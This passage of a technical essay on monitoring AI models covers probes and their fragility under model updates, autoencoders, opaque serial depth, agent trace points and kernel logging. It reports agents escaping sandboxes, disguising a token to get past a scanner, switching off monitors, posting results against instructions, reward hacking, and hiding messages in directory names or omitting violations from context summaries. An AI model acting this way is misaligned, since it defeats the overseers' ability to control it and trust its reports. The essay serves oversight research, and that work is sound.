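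The boundary is narrow, however. The lens gives meaningful readings only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The model does much of its processing without them. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked about the tense. When these directions were suppressed, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well, but heavy suppression reduced its accuracy on questions with several reasoning steps almost to zero.

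A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might therefore never appear in the readings. The lens also has no single entry for concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection", and it doesn't show how concepts relate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that reading this space is sufficient for monitoring. The lens's uneven results in Donnelly and colleagues' test of unspoken evaluation awareness support this caution.

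Of the methods considered here, the lens comes closest to restoring an internal boundary, because it reads many concepts without a separate training set for each and there is evidence that the model uses the concepts the lens reads. But this boundary is a product of training, and no specification requires the next version of the model to keep it. A developer would have to recalculate the lens and repeat the experiments to find out whether the new version still has it.

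### Activations turned into text

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in full sentences. They consist of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the reconstruction close to the original.

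When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the verbaliser without preparation, it produced nonsense. They therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, after which the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to 60–80%, so the descriptions still leave out at least a fifth of the variance.

The descriptions can contain real information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify, among other things, the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of the implanted motive, an auditing agent with the descriptions found the root cause without access to the training data. The descriptions can also have some causal connection to behaviour. Claude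 Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and its activations at the end of the first line seemed to contain that plan. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then converted the change into an activation. Adding this to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Even readable text does not have a specified meaning, because training rewards a good reconstruction, not a true description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that training does not penalise a false addition if the reconstruction stays the same. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

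Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much this matters by having one published autoencoder's own reconstructor compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the correct description above a copy with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above guessing (standard error 6.7 points). This second test had only 35 comparisons, and it treated the verbaliser's own description as correct, so errors in that description could have blurred the result. But the false claims concerned only the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check and more important for oversight.

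It is unclear whether more training leads to more invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of checkable false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard method produced more unsupported details as the descriptions became more useful. The two studies used different models and measures, so both could be right. Chen's alternative rewards a description for how well it characterises the whole range of activations that would fit it. This slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping the gains in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final training phase in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made the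 descriptions vague.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens with a model as large as the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. They read descriptions for recurring themes and check their findings with other methods. Natural language autoencoders are therefore most useful for generating hypotheses to test. They don't provide a boundary where a monitor could trust each statement without checking it.

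### Training a boundary into the network

If ordinary training doesn't fix the meaning of any location inside a network, a developer could try to fix it deliberately. The simplest approach is to divide the network into modules, but this need not determine what each module contains. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the designers specify that a router chooses among the experts for each token, but not which expert handles chemistry, or that any single expert does.

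A stricter design would force information through a narrow module. The global-workspace paper cites two such proposals, the "consciousness prior" and shared-workspace transformers. Information has to pass through such a module only if the residual stream can't carry it around the module. Training would still determine what the module's numbers mean. Suppose a developer trains one number to show whether a user wants help with a weapon, and it is accurate on every test. The rest of the network might still compute its own version and use that instead. To find out whether the network uses the trained number, the developer would have to change it with a hook and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

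Training can also influence what appears in an existing space. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. After this training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's readings even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. When the researchers removed the directions for 63 related words, the model's score on a deception benchmark rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. These directions therefore affected the model's behaviour, but the rest of the improvement depended on something the researchers had not removed.

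A label that developers train into a model can also be narrower than they intended. Donnelly and colleagues trained a § sign into their model and came close to specifying its meaning in advance. But a monitor that relied on the sign would have missed the model's suspicions that its intentions were being tested, which are the suspicions that matter most in a safety test.

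## What happens to an observation point when the model changes

A developer trains a probe on one version of a model, and that version rarely stays in use for long. The developer may fine-tune it, replace it with a new version, serve it with a different number format or different software, or change the architecture. As the rotation example showed, a probe can stop working even if the model's answers stay the same. Whether it still works depends on the kind of change.

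| Change | Hook's address | Vector's size | Probe's direction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Same | Same | Often drifts | Often wrong |
| New version, same dimensions | Usually the same | Same | Usually still ranks well | Often wrong |
| New version, other dimensions | The layer may not exist | Different | Useless without a translation | Needs setting again |
| Number format | Same | Same | Usually survives | Little evidence |
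| Serving software | Names may change | Same | Probably survives | Little evidence |
| Architecture | The place may not exist | May differ | Needs training again | Needs setting again |

A missing layer or a vector of the wrong length usually causes an error, but a direction or threshold that no longer fits the changed model can be found only by testing.

### Fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties: harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models and scored the same test prompts again. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. For comparison, Duan also quantised the models, storing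 their numbers with fewer bits.

| Change | Median change in AUROC | Share of tests with a drop of 0.05 or more | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging. But the QLoRA models had been fine-tuned only for safety, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training, so the difference may come from the training data.

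Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. In 12 further comparisons, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.08, while those that read prompts lost 0.03, which is a problem for monitors that rely on answers.

The information mostly survived fine-tuning. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and left the probe unchanged. Fine-tuning had lowered the AUROC for personal information from about 0.855 to between 0.70 and 0.73, and the repair brought it back to 0.853–0.861.

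If developers use a probe's score as a training signal, the score can become uninformative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

### New versions and the threshold

AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones, so it can stay the same when a threshold stops working. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If a new version of the model raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the new version instead lowers every score by one standard deviation, the monitor flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones. The order of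 the scores, and therefore the AUROC, is the same in all three cases.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real updates. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and ran the same prompts through the next version of the model. They did this for 16 updates of small public models, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset. These are some of the results:

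| Update | AUROC | Change in harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 0.916 → 0.916 | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 0.909 → 0.913 | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
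| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | 0.986 → 0.986 | × 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 differs from the ratio of these two figures because it is an average of ratios over many divisions of the data.) Across all 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

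The monitor's failure after the second Mistral update is the more dangerous one. It caught only half as many harmful prompts as before, and an operator would have seen only fewer alarms.

The largest shifts seem to come when a base model becomes a chat model. All nine tests in the first half of the study started from base models, and in eight of them the false-alarm rate at least doubled. But those tests also used raw text, while most of the later ones used each model's chat format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. Other work on the OLMo models fits the pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the post-trained versions shared nearly the same probe direction (cosine 0.998 or more), while the base model's direction differed from theirs (cosine 0.72 for the 7B model). In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across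 Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at the first stage of post-training and then levelled off. A threshold could still stop working during the later stages, because scores can shift even when the direction stays the same.

Safety training can disturb a safety monitor more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on several datasets. The false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset.

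At the layers Shire and Kim selected, however, none of these fine-tuned models lowered the AUROC enough to meet Duan's criteria for a failed probe. Shire and Kim trained each probe on about 3,200 prompts, to Duan's roughly 600. They also averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token, and used validation to choose the layer and the probe's settings. Any of these differences could have made their probes more robust. They tested only one property, harmfulness.

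### Number formats and serving software

Quantisation damages sparse-autoencoder features more than it damages probes. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), also by Duan, compared features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B before and after quantisation. With 8-bit weights, 98–99% of the active features gave closely matching readings, but with 4-bit weights only 12–15% did. A probe combines thousands of numbers, so small errors may partly cancel, whereas a feature that was barely active can switch off. A monitor such as GateWatch, whose rules depend on a few features, therefore needs retesting after a change to 4-bit weights.

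Changing the hardware seems to matter little. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two generations of Nvidia GPU. The activations were identical to the last bit at only one of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim measured how often a frozen threshold raises false alarms after quantisation. No one appears to have published a test of a frozen probe before and after a switch from one serving engine to another, either. Rounding differences would probably do little harm. The chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, is more likely to cause trouble. In three of Shire and Kim's updates, the template changed along with the weights, and the probes then flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous. The experiment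 can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Models with different dimensions

Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' activations have different lengths. A probe with 4,096 weights can't score a vector of 5,120 numbers. To reuse the probe, a developer would have to translate the new model's activations into the old model's space. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits such translations by running the same neutral, unlabeled text through both models and using regression to predict one model's activations from the other's.

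For a linear probe, the translation has to be applied only once. If *A* is the matrix that turns a new activation *h* into an old one, *c* is a constant vector, and *w* holds the old probe's weights, then

*w*·(*Ah* + *c*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h* + *w*·*c*.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights *A*ᵀ*w*, so the translation adds nothing to the running cost.

The layers have to correspond as well, but a model with 28 layers has no exact counterpart to layer 31 of an 80-layer model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) therefore connects several layers of one model with several of the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. It also took vectors that change the language of an answer and moved them from Gemma-2-2B to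 Gemma-2-9B, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. The models in each pair are small and closely related. No published experiment appears to have moved a probe from a transformer to a successor with a different architecture.

A translation from 5,120 numbers to 4,096 has about 21 million entries to estimate, while a new probe has 5,120. Training a new probe is therefore usually simpler for a developer who still has the labelled training texts. Translation is more useful when the probe came from someone who doesn't share those texts.

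### Retraining a probe

Labelled texts remain usable when the model changes. The developer runs them through the new version, collects new activations and trains the probe again. This doesn't work for labels that describe the model's own behaviour. If a probe is meant to detect wrong answers, the new model has to answer the questions and someone has to grade its answers.

The new probe may even be better than the old one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on versions of OLMo-3 and found that probes on the post-trained models made fewer errors than probes on the base model, regardless of the number of labels.

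How much data the developer needs depends on the property. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four language models write training conversations for three properties. Checkervarty trained probes, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, with 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested them on 14 separate sets. In the main experiment, Checkervarty told the writing models what kinds of conversation the tests contained. The second column shows when doubling the data stopped adding more than 0.01 to the AUROC. The last column shows how well a probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation did on the other kinds.

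| Property | Examples needed | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 110–170 | 0.98 |
| The reply could injure someone | 110–350 for three of the four writing models | 0.86 |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | 350 or more | 0.80 |

Within any one kind of conversation, instruction following is no harder for a probe to learn than the other two properties. For all three, the probe needed a median of only 7 to 11 examples of a given kind to make half its total improvement on that kind. But a reply can ignore an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a document or embellishing a story, and examples of one failure do little to help the probe detect another. A developer can check in advance whether training on one kind of example helps with others by generating a few kinds, training the probe on one and testing it on the rest.

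Without the description of the test conversations, the instruction probes averaged only 0.71 even with 590 examples. Results also varied by model, and no amount of data in the study produced a useful instruction probe on Llama-3.2-1B.

A few hundred examples may be enough to train a probe, but setting its threshold takes more. If the target false-alarm rate is 1%, a threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on the ten highest-scoring ones, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the target. With 5,000 prompts, the typical error falls to about 14% of the target.

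### A release check

The experiments suggest a check that a developer could run before each new version goes into use:

1. Keep a frozen test set that nobody uses for training. It should contain labelled harmful prompts, several thousand ordinary harmless ones, harmless ones that sound dangerous, and prompts as long as those in real traffic, since good scores on short texts may not carry over.
2. Run all of them through the new version with the old probe and threshold. Record the AUROC, the share of harmless prompts flagged and the share of harmful prompts caught.
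3. If only the false-alarm rate has moved, set a new threshold on one half of the harmless prompts and check it on the other half.
4. If the AUROC has fallen, repeat the layer sweep on separate validation data, train a new probe and then set its threshold.
5. If the monitor now catches too few harmful prompts, hold back the release or add another check.

Recording only the AUROC in step 2 would defeat the purpose. Across the layers that Shire and Kim tested in the first half of their study, a rule based on AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts crossed the threshold detected 93.6% of these cases and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the others.

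Step 3 worked well in the same study. A new threshold set on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. However, a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterward with the new threshold. False alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous need to be counted separately. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on ordinary prompts rose by only 17%, but those on XSTest's safe prompts more than doubled.

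A developer who repairs a probe by translating activations also needs step 3. Duan reports that translation alone was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair, but judged this by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried two translation methods, the AUROC stayed high, but one method's false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

The frozen test prompts may also end up in a model's training data. Before fine-tuning on one public safety dataset, Shire and Kim had to remove 7,598 examples whose prompts appeared word for word in their test data.

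### GAVEL's shared rules

Security teams share rules for detecting attacks with tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) proposes similar rules for activations. These rules combine "cognitive elements", which are small parts of what a model is doing or writing about, such as making a threat, creating content or discussing taxation. The rule for a tax scam, for example, requires both the threat and taxation elements.

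A company sets up GAVEL as follows:

1. It takes the rules and, for each element, a few hundred short example texts. Both are plain text and work with any model.
2. It asks its own model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and records the output of the attention parts in a range of layers.
3. It trains a small neural network to recognise all the elements in these activations.
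4. It sets the thresholds on held-out conversations.
5. While the model writes, the network marks the elements it finds, and the software applies the rules to everything marked so far.

GAVEL used 23 elements to detect nine kinds of misuse. On Mistral-7B, it had an average AUROC of 0.99 and raised very few false alarms on harmless conversations about similar topics. It added less than 1% to the time per token. The same texts and rules also worked on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B.

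Only the first step carries over to a new model. Each model needs its own activations, trained neural network and thresholds, and the best range of layers may change too. A Snort rule can match bytes whose meaning is fixed by a network protocol, but a GAVEL rule matches the outputs of a neural network that each company trains for itself. Two companies could therefore use the same rule and flag different conversations. Shared test conversations would let them compare results, so they may be as useful as shared rules.

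The test results are also less reassuring than their averages. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the misuse conversations. In one collection of more natural chatbot conversations, GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. GAVEL's developers presented it at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes it as still a research project.

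### Opaque serial depth

A new architecture can also change how much a monitor could learn from the model's text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest sequence of computing steps a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as a word in its chain of thought.

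To count the steps, they break the model down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU has a depth of four, with one step for the multiplications, two for adding four numbers in pairs, and one for ReLU. The exact depth of a large model is too hard to find, because a cleverer arrangement might need fewer steps, so they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of *T* tokens, the bound is

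11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

or 11,662 at the maximum length of 131,072 tokens. The length of the text hardly matters, because each new token is readable and ends the chain.

| Design | What the opaque depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning as text | The number of layers, and slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network | The number of layers plus the length of the text |
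| Transformer that feeds vectors back as its "thoughts" | The number of layers times the number of thoughts |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No limit |

If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B fed back 1,000 vectors before answering, its bound would be about 11.7 million. Each vector would be an obvious place for a hook, but the vector's meaning would be unspecified.

The depth assigned to a model depends heavily on what counts as readable. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them repeatedly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give it the depth of a single pass if every draft counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, though future models may not. But one of the alternative definitions in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) puts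 diffusion models in the high-depth group. That definition would give a low depth to models that reason in discrete symbols with no meaning in any human language, even though no monitor could simply read those symbols.

The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much takes place, and it is only a rough guide for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same automatic method to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they suggest that experts reduce depth. But the first model has 28 layers and the second has 48, which probably explains much of the gap.

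### Reporting changes before they spread

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification. These include internal research models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies could report the depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth. Instead of inspecting the design, the outside verifier could interview employees, who would have a way to report false statements.

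Under the proposal, companies would also test whether their models can hide their reasoning from a monitor, and would publish a policy on how they would trade performance against readable reasoning. These additions are important because measuring depth doesn't capture some risks. Redwood Research points out that agents could pass parts of their key-value caches to each other, which might let them communicate in an unreadable form while adding little depth.

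In *Loss of Oversight*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examine the wider problem. They are mainly concerned that oversight now relies on properties of AI systems that nobody has guaranteed, such as readable reasoning and memories stored as text. They interviewed 25 experts, reviewed the literature and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. They conclude that it probably will without intervention, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in vectors will become dominant.

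Internal readings would be the natural fallback if a model's text became less informative. Taylor and colleagues call them promising but not yet mature enough to make up for that loss. Companies are starting to use simple probes in products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, preserve the properties that oversight depends on, and invest in new methods.

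Future systems may keep updating their weights between sessions, which would make probes particularly hard to check. Such a model would have no single release at which to run a check, and two copies working for different customers could diverge. The operator would have to run the frozen test set on each copy on a schedule, and a probe's threshold could be wrong for the whole time between two checks.

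## Observation points in agent software

When a company runs a model as an agent, software called the agent scaffold gives the model tools, stores its notes and calls it again after every step. Because programmers wrote the scaffold, a monitoring program can copy values from it that have a specified format. A new version of the model can make a probe unreliable without any visible sign, but it usually leaves the scaffold unchanged. A company that rents a closed model can set up observation points in the scaffold itself, even though it can't access the model's activations.

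### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why a program's tests have started to fail, and to repair the program. A monitor could take readings at nine points along the way:

1. **Model call.** The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools. A monitor can copy the whole request, along with the time and the number of tokens.
2. **Chain of thought.** The model writes that a newly released library probably caused the failure.
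3. **Tool request.** The model outputs a request for the tool `run_command` with the argument `make test`. A monitor that reads the request before the scaffold carries it out can still stop the action.
4. **Tool result.** The scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the model's context. Text from outside enters here, including any instructions that an attacker has hidden in it.
5. **Memory write.** The agent saves a note about the faulty library to a file that later sessions will read.
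6. **Context summary.** After some hours, the conversation no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text that the model can take in at once. The agent summarises its earlier work, and the scaffold replaces the old text with the summary.
7. **Start of a sub-agent.** The agent gives a second agent the job of finding an older version of the library.
8. **Message between agents.** The second agent reports which version works.
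9. **Network traffic.** The machine downloads that version from a package server.

Most of these records combine fields in a specified format with free text.

| Point | What has a specified format | What is free text |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model name, settings, token counts | The messages |
| Chain of thought | At most, markers for its start and end | Everything else |
| Tool request | Tool name, names and types of the arguments | The content of any text argument |
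| Tool result | The request it answers, often an error code | The output |
| Memory write | File name, time | The note |
| Context summary | Time, the messages it replaces | The summary |
| Start of a sub-agent | Identifiers of both agents, model name | The instructions |
| Message between agents | Sender, recipient, time | The message |
| Network traffic | Addresses, ports, sizes | The data sent, usually in encrypted form |

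A tool's specified format may guarantee very little about its input. For example, `run_command` accepts any text. If the scaffold instead offers `install_package`, which takes a package name and a version number, a monitor can compare both values with an approved list. Narrow tools therefore make an agent easier to monitor, but they also limit what it can do.

Even a narrow field can carry content its designer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that wrote messages to each other in the names of directories on a package server. Each name was valid, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted it.

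The agent decides what goes into the context summary. If it breaks a rule in the first hour and leaves the violation out of the summary, a reviewer who reads only the current context two hours later will find no sign of it. The scaffold should therefore keep the text that a summary replaces, at least until a monitor has read that text.

### Trace standards

Records from nine points are hard to use unless a monitor can tell which ones belong to the same task. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, solves this with traces, which are made up of spans. Each span records the name, start and end times, and attributes of one operation, along with the identifiers of its trace and of the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole task as a tree.

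OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for an agent's operations, such as `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `invoke_agent` for the start of an agent's work. They also define names for attributes such as the model and the number of tokens. One monitoring program can therefore read traces from scaffolds that different companies built. But recording the text of prompts, answers and tool arguments, which may contain personal data, is optional. A trace without this text might show when an agent ran a command and how long it took, but not what the command was.

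*Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything*, a blog post by the error-tracking software company Sentry, shows the trace of a typical agent run. A web request starts a research agent, which calls a Claude model three times and uses two tools. The agent then uses a third tool to hand over to a writing agent, which calls a Gemini model and uses one more tool. The complete trace has 11 spans. The example also shows a limit of internal readings, since a probe in the Claude model would record nothing while the Gemini model wrote the answer.

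To save money, many operators keep only a sample of their traces. Sentry's tools for JavaScript and Python decide at the first span whether to keep a trace, and all later spans follow that decision. At a sampling rate of 10%, the operator therefore loses all record of nine runs in ten. Sentry's developer noticed this while investigating a failed tool call whose record was missing. The timing is also a problem for safety monitoring, because a decision made before the agent has done anything can't favour suspicious runs. An operator could hold the spans and decide when the run ends, but some agents run for days.

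A more serious limitation is that a trace contains only what the scaffold reports. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions a model that used a command to start a second session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with approval requests turned off. Unless the new session sent its own spans, the first agent's trace would show the command but not the work done in the new session. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

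### Recording by the operating system

The operating system can record an agent's actions without relying on the scaffold. Suppose `make test` starts a script, which opens a file of passwords and connects to a computer on the internet. The scaffold's trace contains one tool call and any text the script printed. The Linux kernel handles at least three system calls: `execve` when the script starts, `openat` when it opens the file, and `connect` when it contacts the other computer. A recorder attached to the kernel's tracepoints can copy the arguments of all three. It can also copy the IDs of each process and its parent, which lets a monitor trace the connection back to the agent's command.

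Kernel records of system calls have a fixed meaning, unlike activations. A program cannot open a file or a network connection without the kernel, so these records don't depend on what the agent writes about its own behaviour. But they don't show the purpose of an action. The system call is the same whether an agent reads a configuration file to repair a program or to look for passwords.

Recording every system call would produce far too much data, because building a large program can involve hundreds of thousands of them. It makes more sense to record only a few kinds, such as program starts, new connections and changes of privileges. The kernel identifies processes rather than agents, so the operator also needs a way to match processes to agents. A simple way is to run each agent in its own container, an isolated part of the system with its own identifier.

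Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so the kernel can record which machine a program contacted, but usually not which page it asked for. If all outgoing traffic has to pass through a gateway that decrypts it, the gateway can record the full request. The gateway then holds sensitive data and needs strong protection.

An agent can also cause actions on a machine that nobody is recording. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could reach OpenAI's internal package server and found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them. A recorder inside a sandbox would have logged only connections to a permitted server, because the server itself sent the forbidden requests. The agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster, and software with such access can often switch off a local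 recorder or alter its files. It is therefore safer to send each record immediately to a separate machine for which the agents have no credentials.

### Single actions and long sessions

Checking each action separately works badly when an agent keeps looking for ways around a refusal, because each step can look acceptable even when no one would approve the whole plan. OpenAI's July post on long-running models describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then disguised the token so the scanner no longer recognised it. It said in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

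OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the entire session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI describes the cases they missed as low in severity. In one missed case, every command had stopped responding, and the model tried to end all the processes it had permission to end, but the command timed out. OpenAI's severity rating seems too low for this case, because the damage would have depended on what else was running if the command had worked.

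When a session is reviewed matters as much as how much of its text is reviewed. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents read sessions only after they had ended. This is reasonable for sessions of a few minutes, but the long-running model could work for hours or days. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the same competition had already seen it and used the method.

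### Reading the chain of thought

System calls show an agent's actions, while the chain of thought may show why it chose them. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. A monitor can read such text without being trained on the model's activations. However, a model may not write down the considerations that lead to its actions, and its next version may write down fewer of them.

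*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study that found chains of thought more useful to a monitor than actions and answers alone, measures this usefulness with a number called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of misbehaviour caught × share of harmless cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehaviour and clears 90% of the harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the score tends to rise as the chain of thought gets longer. An agent that acts after only a few words of reasoning leaves the monitor little evidence to judge. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer, though this takes more computation.

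The measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether a monitor is practical. A monitor that catches 72% of the misbehaviour and clears every harmless case could also score 0.72. In a million harmless turns, it would raise no false alarms, while the monitor that clears 90% of harmless cases would raise 100,000.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors". One concern is that the model has more control over what its chain of thought contains. Another is that models might misbehave without writing any reasoning first. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the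 increase in control in later training runs, and is also investigating alternatives, including methods based on activations.

Training can make the problem worse if a grader lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought reveals misconduct, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally gave graders the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research reviewed the report and mostly agreed with the analysis. Such accidents are a reason to check what each grader receives.

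### Probes for reward hacking

Probes can be used to look for misconduct that an agent doesn't write about. An obvious target is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary cause of the Hugging Face incident, where the agents were trying to look up solutions to their test.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built probes on this signal and claims they can detect the behaviour efficiently and in real time. Goodfire sells software for interpreting models, so these are a vendor's claims. A probe's accuracy also can't show that a model "knows" it is reward hacking. The probe might be detecting something else that occurs alongside reward hacking, such as the task being impossible or the agent having just opened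 a file of tests. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on honest agents in the same situations.

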